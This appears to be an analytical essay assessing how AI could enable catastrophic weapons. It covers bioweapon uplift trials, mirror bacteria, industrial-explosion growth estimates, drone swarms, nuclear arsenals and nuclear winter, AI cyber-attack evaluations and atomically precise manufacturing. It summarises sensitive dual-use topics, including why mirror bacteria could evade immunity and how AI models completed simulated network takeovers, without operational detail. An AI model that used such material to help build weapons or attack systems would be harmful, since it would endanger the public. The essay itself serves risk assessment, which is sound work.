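Sceptics about AI and biological weapons often appeal to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by watching others, and find hard to put into words. If making a pathogen depends on tacit knowledge, a chatbot that communicates in words does not remove the hardest barrier.

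Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that this objection creates a false sense of security. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, as well as past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They conclude that words can convey the main things such a project needs. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged their guidance on recovering a live virus to be accurate. In their view, AI can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

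Their evidence doesn't establish that much. Making explosives is different from doing virology, and one success doesn't show how many other people tried and failed. More importantly, accurate instructions are of little use to someone who can't follow them. Hong and colleagues tested whether people could carry out the work with help from newer models, and nearly everyone failed to complete the core sequence. Test scores had suggested otherwise. According to METR, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

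The trial doesn't prove the sceptics right either. Growing cells is supposed to be a good example of a tacit skill, learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video can convey some of what text can't.

Some of the failures had little to do with manual skill. One of the hardest tasks required analysing DNA sequences, and the AI models often got the sequences and materials wrong. These are errors of explicit knowledge, where AI models have been improving fastest. Better models might therefore help novices more than the 2025 models did, even if hands-on skill remains just as hard to teach. It is unclear how much more, because the published results don't separate failures caused by bad advice from those caused by lack of practice.

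### What developers know about expert use

Anthropic has separate thresholds for AI help with producing existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and new kinds (CB-2). When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections against such uses as a precaution.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the models' safety tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A model below that threshold therefore isn't necessarily harmless, and the judgment also needs to be read with caution because Anthropic was assessing its own product.

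Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed they were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

The same document, published in September, describes five cases of research that Anthropic thought could help someone develop biological weapons. Three concerned viruses and two toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

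One researcher spent several weeks using Anthropic's models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety filters restricted the researcher to the weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. In another case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters didn't block it because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but Anthropic thinks the findings could be just as useful to someone trying to strengthen it.

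The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls these cases "potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic does. The newspaper also reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Often nobody outside a programme can tell whether its research is legitimate. Most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science, though it was ultimately a biological weapons programme.

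Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern want its models for research with both peaceful and military uses, not as a sign that an AI-assisted threat is imminent. Its review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is good evidence of demand among experts but weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Measuring uplift would require the kind of trial that METR's post describes as harder to run.

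### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the best-developed example of an organism unlike anything in nature, though nobody has made them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In mirror bacteria, all these molecules would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse everything at once, so mirror bacteria could come only from a laboratory.

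*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if somebody made mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and some had regarded creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Most were sceptical at first that there was any major risk, but the group recommended that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence of its safety emerges.

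The concern about mirror bacteria starts with the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror molecule fits the body's receptors poorly, much as a left hand fits a right glove. The body normally cuts foreign proteins into pieces and displays them to immune cells, which helps start antibody production. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

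Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked. Most pathogens depend on adaptations to particular hosts, but mirror bacteria might not need any, so a single strain could infect people, animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria would also have an advantage outside the body. Viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many creatures that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species with few natural predators. If they became established in soil or water, they could repeatedly expose people, livestock and crops to infection.

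Mirror bacteria might starve, because many nutrients also have a handedness and the bacteria would be badly equipped to use the natural forms. The authors acknowledge this disadvantage, but note that many common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that these are available in many environments. A population of bacteria grows if its members multiply faster than they die. Mirror bacteria would probably feed less well but lose fewer of their number to predators, though nobody has measured either effect in a mirror organism.

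The evidence on immunity is also indirect, because it comes from isolated molecules rather than living cells. The authors expect mirror bacteria to evade many of the immune mechanisms that depend on handedness, but it is unclear how well the remaining defences would work. Their most alarming claim is that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they attach no probability to it. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the authors, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there is not yet enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The decisive experiment would be to make a mirror bacterium, which the group wants to prevent.

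A mirror bacterium would be very difficult to make. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* cites them for the same minimum, so it isn't independent confirmation. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. It quotes Jack Szostak, one of Adamala's co-authors, who thinks mirror life is probably still some way off but could come sooner if only a few parts are hard.

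A technology explosion would shorten the wait for mirror bacteria. If progress ran at seven times its ordinary speed, the estimated 10 to 50 years would become roughly 1.5 to 7 years. The speed-up might be smaller because the work involves a lot of laboratory chemistry. The estimates also presumably assume that people keep trying to create mirror bacteria, and limits on the research could cause a much longer delay than slow experiments would.

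The barriers to mirror bacteria are almost the reverse of those that stopped the novices in Boston. No amateur could create them for a long time, but a laboratory accident might be enough to release them. Their most likely creators would be capable scientists at a well-funded institution, perhaps hoping to produce longer-lasting medicines. After the first success, mirror bacteria would be easier to make because others could copy the method. Adamala and colleagues say built-in safeguards wouldn't solve this, since they would be comparatively easy to remove.

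### Whether one release could kill most people

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that without very substantial defensive preparations, such as stockpiles of hazmat suits, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. They compare this with the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of everyone in Europe.

The share of humanity a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. Both have to be very high for a disease to kill most people. A pathogen that infected 80% of the world and killed half of those it infected would still kill only 40% of humanity. A deadly disease also may not spread easily. Bird flu, for example, has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, according to Anthropic, but it doesn't spread efficiently from person to person.

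MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that engineers could make a pathogen that spreads faster than natural ones, resists treatment, lies dormant and kills nearly everyone it infects. They don't argue that one organism could do all of this, or estimate the chance that anyone could build one. People would also change their behaviour once they understood the danger, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, which would reduce infections even without special equipment. It is reasonable to worry that the technology to engineer such a virus might exist one day, but the evidence about novices and current AI models doesn't show that it is near.

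A note to the same passage cites the longer technical report on mirror bacteria. These bacteria may be a more plausible source of harm on this scale, because they could persist in the environment without passing from person to person, and isolating the sick would not remove them. Hazmat suits would also be much less effective against them, since a suit might protect its wearer but not the crops and animals that person eats. Adamala and colleagues also considered mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, and concluded that these could prevent only a fraction of the harm because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

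## Drones, nuclear arsenals and the growth of industry

Unlike pathogens, which copy themselves, drones and nuclear warheads have to be manufactured, so the danger they pose depends heavily on how much industry can produce. An industrial explosion could raise production so far that weapons which already exist, or nearly exist, would become much more destructive through numbers alone.

### How industry could multiply itself

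According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), people today consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there are too few workers to staff extra factories. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on global risks.

Capable robots would first take over jobs in existing factories and help build new ones. The new factories would produce more robots, along with the machines and power stations that robots need. If robots could also do the mining, construction and repairs, the whole system could keep doubling without more people.

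MacAskill and Moorhouse use two examples to illustrate how fast industry could grow. In the first, a company pays $100,000 for a robot that replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year. The robot works almost around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. Electricity, computing and wear cost $25,000, leaving $225,000 a year, a return of 225% (though their footnote says 200%). The robot pays for itself in a little over five months. The owner of a large fleet who continuously reinvested all the earnings in more robots would double the fleet in under four months.

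Returns like these depend on a robot's work staying as valuable as a person's, so they couldn't last once robots were plentiful and competing with one another. If the value of their work fell by four-fifths, to $50,000 a year, the same robot would make a profit of only $25,000 a year and take four years to pay for itself. Cheaper robots would partly make up for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a robot would cost around 97.5% less by the time factories were making a billion a year, if robot prices fell as solar panel prices have, by about 20% with each doubling of total production. The example explains why investors would rush to build robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast industry as a whole could grow.

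In the second example, automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. After two years there are 1.75 times as many factories, so the doubling time is 2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.75, or about 2.5 years. The two-year figure is a rough assumption, based on the one to three years it takes to build a power plant or a high-tech factory. A better estimate would count everything that goes into a factory, including the steel and the machines that make the machines.

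Binder attempts such a count using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder's calculation replaces their human workers with robots and computer chips. An economy that reinvested everything could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. One that reinvested half would double every 20 months. The calculation assumes no new technology. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

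Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar doubling time of about a year, based on how long a dollar's worth of factories and machines takes to produce another dollar's worth of value. One author acknowledged in the comments that this assumes people reinvest everything. If they continued consuming 80% of output, each doubling would take five times as long.

The choice of doubling time makes an enormous difference over ten years.

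| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested | 1 year | 1,000-fold | 10 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 64-fold | 17 years |
| Three-quarters of factories build factories | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 25 years |
| One-fifth of output reinvested | 5 years | 4-fold | 50 years |

These rates apply only to the automated part of the economy, which would start small. If it began at 1% of the size of today's industry and doubled every 2.5 years, it would take more than 16 years to reach the same size. Converting existing factories would shorten this time. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

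MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week. The comparison is weak because a fly grows from ready-made food, while industry has to smelt copper and make computer chips.

### What could slow the growth

None of this starts until robots can do most physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. Binder thinks control is the missing part, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder also expects that any AI that can do every remote job will be able to operate a robot.

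*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the possibility that AI automates physical work long after cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that everyday movement is often harder for computers than abstract reasoning. In the paper's numerical example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The example assumes that physical work takes about ten million times as much computation and that computing power grows by roughly 20% a year. If computing power instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for running AI models, physical work would be automated after about 20 years, still some 17 years after cognitive work. The numbers are only illustrative, but a gap that long would give governments much more time to prepare for an industrial explosion than for new pathogens.

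*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The parts closest to running short were precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into turning force at a joint. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none are used for anything else. Assembly workers seem to be less of a constraint, since making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, most without highly advanced skills. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, assuming ordinary human managers and no robots that build robots.

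Mines expand more slowly than factories. In its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that copper supply in 2035 will fall 25% short of demand. A copper mine takes around 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to *Acid test*, a news report on the outlook. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* used similar figures to argue that mining would limit how fast the rest of industry could grow. One of its authors replied that a three-year construction time for mines doesn't limit industry to doubling every three years, because builders could open eight times as many mines in each three-year round. This is correct if geologists have already found the deposits and investors will pay for mines three years before anyone needs the metal, but finding new deposits would take longer.

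Supplies can also fail for political reasons. China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earth elements in April 2025, and the IEA reports that some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. Many electric motors use rare-earth magnets, so a country with plenty of robot factories could still depend on a rival for small amounts of these metals.

Energy also limits how fast industry can grow. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and concluded that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself any faster. A large field of panels could grow slightly faster, because the energy it produces can go into new panels straight away. If all of it did, the field would double in 0.69 (ln 2) times the payback period, or between eight months and almost three years. Factories need energy for other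 purposes too, so real growth would be slower until panels improved. Binder similarly finds that an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

Governments could slow this industrial growth by refusing permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face intense pressure not to, because a country that waived permits and grew as fast as it could would soon have most of the world's industry. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, including weapons. But only governments that believed in such growth would feel this pressure, and many would have to change their laws before they had seen much of it.

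Given these obstacles, it seems implausible that industry would double every year from the start. Doubling every two or three years looks achievable once robots can do most physical work, and would make industry ten to thirty times larger in ten years.

### Drone swarms

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. They allow 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres for each drone but give the volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. Ten billion drones would take up 320,000 cubic metres, while their example hangar, at 76 × 180 × 19 metres, holds about 260,000. That is just about enough for one drone for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The mistake matters little because the order of magnitude is right.

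Making the drones would be harder than storing them. Denain and Rivière put the world's output of drones of all kinds at about 16 million in 2025. At that rate, making ten billion would take more than 600 years. They think manufacturers could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged, and they call 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible. Even at 500 million a year, ten billion drones would take 20 years. Beetle-sized drones would use less material than ordinary ones, but industry would have to learn to mass-produce miniature motors, batteries and sensors.

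MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that someone could build such an army "quickly and secretively". Building it quickly would require an industrial explosion to be well under way. An order for hundreds of times the world's yearly drone output would be hard to keep secret, unless one country's industry had already grown far beyond everyone else's.

The drones would also have to reach people, and their small batteries would limit their range. A beetle-sized drone that could fly for half an hour at 20 miles an hour, about the speed of a bumblebee, would travel ten miles in still air. An attacker would therefore need to bring drones within ten miles of everyone on Earth before anybody raised the alarm. Each drone would then have to find a person whom no other drone had attacked, and closed windows would stop many of them. An attack on one city or one army would avoid most of these difficulties,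 so swarms seem much more likely to change wars between states than to kill most of humanity.

Larger drones are already effective weapons. The war in Ukraine raised production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, to more than two million a year. Denain and Rivière note that this production began in workshops, without traditional factories. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread destructive technology, gives another example, a campaign in which drones disabled a third of Ukraine's electricity grid within a week, even though only about 20% of them survived the defences.

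The essay attributes the weaknesses of such drones largely to navigation. They rely on satellite signals and human pilots, so defenders can jam them, and they fly slowly enough for air defences to shoot them down. A drone that could navigate on its own would be much harder to jam and could chase a moving target. Defenders would then have to rely on shooting drones down, and much would depend on the cost of doing so for each one.

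MacAskill and Moorhouse say that building and operating a drone swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $20,000 and a missile that can destroy it costs $400,000. An attacker who launches five drones spends $100,000. Defenders who stop four of them with one missile each spend $1.6 million, and the fifth drone still gets through. If interceptor drones costing $20,000 each could do the same job, stopping four would cost $80,000, less than the attacker spent. Automated factories could make interceptors as easily as attack drones, so it isn't clear that mass production would favour the attacker for long. The target's value also matters, since a $400,000 missile is worth buying if it saves a power station.

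### Larger nuclear arsenals

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the explosive power of the world's weapons rose about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, as states invented nuclear weapons and then mass-produced them. They argue that if the world's industry became orders of magnitude larger, states could enlarge their nuclear arsenals by a similar factor.

Growth in explosive power overstates growth in destruction. The radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful devastates about a hundred times the area. A thousand of the smaller bombs would do more damage than the large one, until they began to fall on places that earlier bombs had destroyed.

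Every warhead also needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. *AI and Cheap Weapons* contrasts nuclear weapons with biological ones because a bomb-maker with free expert advice would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. Even for civilian fuel, the IEA describes the world's capacity for uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, as tight. Three countries have around 70% of conversion and enrichment capacity. Warheads also need missiles, submarines or aircraft to carry them. Robots could build all of these, so neither fissile material nor delivery would be a firm barrier for a large state with ten or twenty years to spare.

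Lack of motive is a stronger limit on arsenals. The world economy has more than doubled since the explosive power of nuclear arsenals peaked in the 1980s, yet arsenals have shrunk. States have long been able to afford far more warheads than they own. They cut their arsenals because the Cold War ended, treaties helped, and a few hundred warheads that survive an attack are enough to destroy an enemy's largest cities. A state would therefore need a reason, not just the money, to build a thousand times as many. Missile defence might provide one (see "Why states or small groups might use such weapons"). A government that expected a rival's defences to stop 90% of its warheads would need ten times as many to threaten the same damage.

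### Whether nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter

The worst effect of a larger nuclear arsenal might come from smoke. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires would carry some of it above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. In the 1980s, scientists warned that a large nuclear war could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight around the world, according to the announcement of the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). With less sunlight, crops could fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The US Congress requested the report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

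The amount of soot that stays aloft is roughly the area burned multiplied by the fuel per square kilometre, the share of fuel that turns into soot and the share of soot that rises high enough. Nobody can test these four factors at full scale, and if one research team's figure for each is twice another's, its estimate of the soot will be sixteen times as high. The National Academies committee worked through similar stages, starting from four scenarios that range from a single detonation to large exchanges.

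Some climate models predict severe cooling after a nuclear war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes abrupt cooling that begins within weeks, is worst two to three years after the war and affects both hemispheres, but notes that other research disputes how severe the effects would be. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists were still divided four months after the National Academies published their study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The study's committee wanted researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

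Like the sceptics, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. They think one would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. They support the first claim with a single citation and don't define "catastrophic", so it deserves little confidence while specialists disagree. The second claim is plausible, though soot would not increase in proportion to warheads. Cities contain a limited amount of fuel, and a state with a hundred times as many warheads would have to use most of them on places that were already burning or had little to burn.

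Under the more pessimistic models, a nuclear war could already cause a global famine, so extra warheads would add comparatively little to that danger. But if today's arsenals are too small to cause one, as sceptics argue, an industrial explosion could let states build arsenals that are large enough.

### Waste heat

Industrial growth could do great harm even if nobody built a weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the damage to nature from a wave of mining and construction, and then give an extreme example in which nuclear fusion produces half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet would have to become hotter to radiate it into space. The temperature at which the Earth loses as much energy as it receives is

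T = [(S(1 − a)/4 + F) / σ]^(1/4)

*S* is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and *a* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. *F* is the extra heat per square metre, and σ is a physical constant that links temperature to radiation. Dividing by 4 averages the sunlight over the whole globe. Without extra heat, *T* is about 255 kelvins (−18°C). The surface is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat.

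The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre. If fusion added half of that, *T* would rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/4), a warming of about 27 kelvins, or 27°C. But the example refers to all the sunlight that falls on Earth, including the part the Earth reflects. Half of that is 170 watts per square metre, which would cause a warming of about 37 kelvins. MacAskill and Moorhouse give "around 25K", which is close to the first answer but well below the one their wording implies.

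Either would be disastrous, but industry would have to grow a great deal first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the world's energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. Half of all incoming sunlight is more than 4,000 times as much, so energy use would have to double about twelve times to reach it. That would take 12 years if energy use doubled every year, 30 years if it doubled every 2.5 years, and about 56 years if it grew at 15% a year, a rate the paper takes from the growth of AI infrastructure. However, AI infrastructure is a small part of the energy system, and the whole system could hardly keep growing that fast without something like an industrial explosion.

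Serious warming would begin much earlier. If fusion raised the world's energy use a hundredfold, it would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre, roughly the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Fusion-powered industry would reach that level after about seven doublings, and it would heat every country, including those that had built no fusion plants. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough for a hundredfold increase, though panels that convert a fifth of the light would need at least five times that area.

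## Cyber weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and unforeseen weapons

Cyber weapons are software, so they don't require the laboratories needed for pathogens or the factories needed for drones and warheads. Atomically precise manufacturing, by contrast, would require machines that nobody yet knows how to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless chose it as one of their four main examples of destructive technology and left cyber weapons out.

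### Four lists compared

Three other groups have drawn up similar lists, and all of them include cyber weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask which "superweapons" might let one state dominate its rivals. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses on weapons that AI could put within reach of small groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants.

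| Authors | What they list | What they were looking for |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals, atomically precise manufacturing | Technologies that could cause a global catastrophe |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cyber weapons, electromagnetic-pulse devices, drones, ways to find submarines and mobile missiles, tools for deceiving an enemy, missile defence | Ways for one state to dominate others |
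| *AI and Cheap Weapons* | Biological, chemical and cyber weapons, autonomous drones, mirror bacteria | Weapons that AI could make cheap |
| Federation of American Scientists | Biological attack, nuclear and radiological threats, cyberattack, mass disinformation, loss of control over AI | Worst cases in the fields that the workshops covered |

Most of the differences come from the questions being asked. Hendrycks and colleagues include sensors and missile defences, which would kill nobody on their own, because a state that could find a rival's submarines or shoot down its missiles might stop fearing retaliation. They discuss pathogens separately, as a danger from terrorists. Chemical weapons belong on a list of weapons that expert advice could make cheaper, but they are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe because they don't spread from person to person.

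Of the lists, the federation's is the most focused on present threats. The federation concluded in May 2026 that AI was "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm" but was lowering barriers and speeding up familiar kinds of attack. It added that more capable systems might create new threats, but didn't explore that possibility in detail. Its list therefore omits atomically precise manufacturing, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include because they look ahead to a century of further progress.

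All four groups worry about biology, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. For example, three of them rely on the same scientists' warning about mirror bacteria.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss cyberattacks as a means of seizing power. They point out that if a country hands its army over to AI, an attacker who hacks the army gains control of it rather than just disabling it. The damage a cyber weapon can do therefore depends on what people have connected to their networks, and could grow a great deal even if the weapon doesn't improve.

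### Measured progress in cyber capability

Cyber weapons are the one case where researchers can already measure rapid progress directly. Researchers can test an AI system by having it attack a simulated network while a computer records how far it gets, and they can repeat the test as often as they like without harming anyone. By comparison, a laboratory trial of biological skills took eight weeks and produced nine successes.

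The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses two kinds of test. In the simpler one, a model solves separate security puzzles that each require a particular skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

Real attacks require many skills in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all the steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute noted that the best models two years earlier could barely manage beginners'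 tasks.

The model finished 3 of its 10 attempts. About a month later, a newer version finished 6 of 10 (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would still finish at least three more attempts than the older one in about one comparison in eight. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so some of the improvement is probably real.

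When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step produces a much larger gain in the chance of completing it. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish the whole attack only 3% of the time. Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. This is one reason a model can seem harmless for years and then become capable of completing such an attack within months.

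The institute's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. METR's horizon covers more kinds of computer work than hacking, and results on cyber tasks have recently exceeded their own earlier trend. The Decoder reports that the latest models are now too capable for the institute's tests and that the jump was too large for reliable forecasting. Harder tests would make measurement possible again, but the institute would have to build them faster than models learn to pass them.

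These results measure how well AI can attack computers. They don't show that AI has accelerated science in general, and much of the skill they measure is applying methods that human experts already know. The difference between applying known methods and advancing science matters less here than in biology, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is already most of the weapon.

### What would make a cyberattack a global catastrophe

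The institute's simulation ends when the attacker controls one company's network. The costliest cyberattack on record, the NotPetya malware of 2017, spread by itself through companies in many countries and caused over $10 billion in damage. The Federation of American Scientists compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost more than $10 trillion, about a thousand times as much. The pandemic also killed millions of people, whereas most of NotPetya's victims lost data and weeks of work. If such attacks only became more frequent, they would be very expensive but would not obviously threaten civilisation.

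A cyberattack could kill very large numbers of people if it stopped essential services for longer than people could live without them. In the federation's worst case, attackers strike power grids, banks, transport and hospitals together, and each failure makes the others harder to repair. After several weeks without electricity, a city would run short of clean water, food and medicine. An outage would be a global catastrophe only if it lasted that long in many countries at once. Different countries use different equipment, and engineers can run some of it by hand, so a single piece of malware would be unlikely to disable all of it.

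That protection is weaker than it should be. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws in their software for years, sometimes decades. They may be unable to interrupt the service, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. Popular web browsers, by contrast, receive frequent repairs. An AI system that found flaws quickly would therefore do the most lasting damage to the systems people most depend on.

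A cyberattack could also start a war. The victim might not know who was responsible or whether the damage was deliberate, and the federation worries that governments would respond with military force. A country that lost contact with its early-warning sensors during a crisis might think a nuclear attack had begun. Because missiles would then do the damage, an intrusion far simpler than the institute's 32-step simulation could be enough.

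Tests of AI's hacking ability show that it can do work that once took a skilled team, so many more people could soon attempt serious intrusions. The tests don't measure how long a damaged power grid would stay down or how a frightened government would react. *AI and Cheap Weapons* ranks cyber weapons as a less immediate threat than biological or chemical ones, though it predicts that hacking will be among the first fields in which AI surpasses people. That ranking fits the evidence, which is strong on how fast AI's hacking ability is growing but weak on how many people it could kill. The ranking would need revising if armies came to depend on AI that an intruder could take over.

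### Atomically precise manufacturing

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. In the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would control where each reaction takes place. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a tiny machine part that holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the object being built. A bond forms at that spot, and the part withdraws to collect another molecule. Larger machines then join the finished pieces.

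MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the eventual goal of atomically precise manufacturing to a 3D printer that could assemble almost any stable arrangement of atoms from cheap raw materials. It could make computer chips, targeted medicines and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but also the other weapons on their list, mirror bacteria and what they call non-biological viruses. Much of the danger comes from this versatility. Laboratory suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, but the owner of such a machine would have little need to order from them.

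Living cells show that some form of atomically precise manufacturing is possible. A ribosome, one of the cell's molecular machines, joins amino acids in the order specified by a genetic message, at up to about 20 a second in bacteria. However, ribosomes work in water and use only about twenty standard building blocks, and the chains they make have to fold into shape by themselves. Their existence therefore doesn't show that a machine could build a computer chip or a diamond in the same way.

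The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to do this, because the fingers are made of atoms too. He also argued that an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. He added that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. A billion machines would need only a week, so the proposal depends on machines that can make more machines.

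Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bring molecules together precisely without fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes could do this but asked how they would work without water, and how anything that worked in water could make materials such as steel. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes and would resemble factories, with conveyors and positioning devices.

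Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley was still right to ask which chemical reactions the machines would use. Calculations could make particular reactions look plausible, but neither man could point to a working machine.

The US National Research Council examined atomically precise manufacturing for Congress in *A Matter of Size* (2006) and didn't rule it out. Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would run, how many errors they would make or how efficient they could become. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

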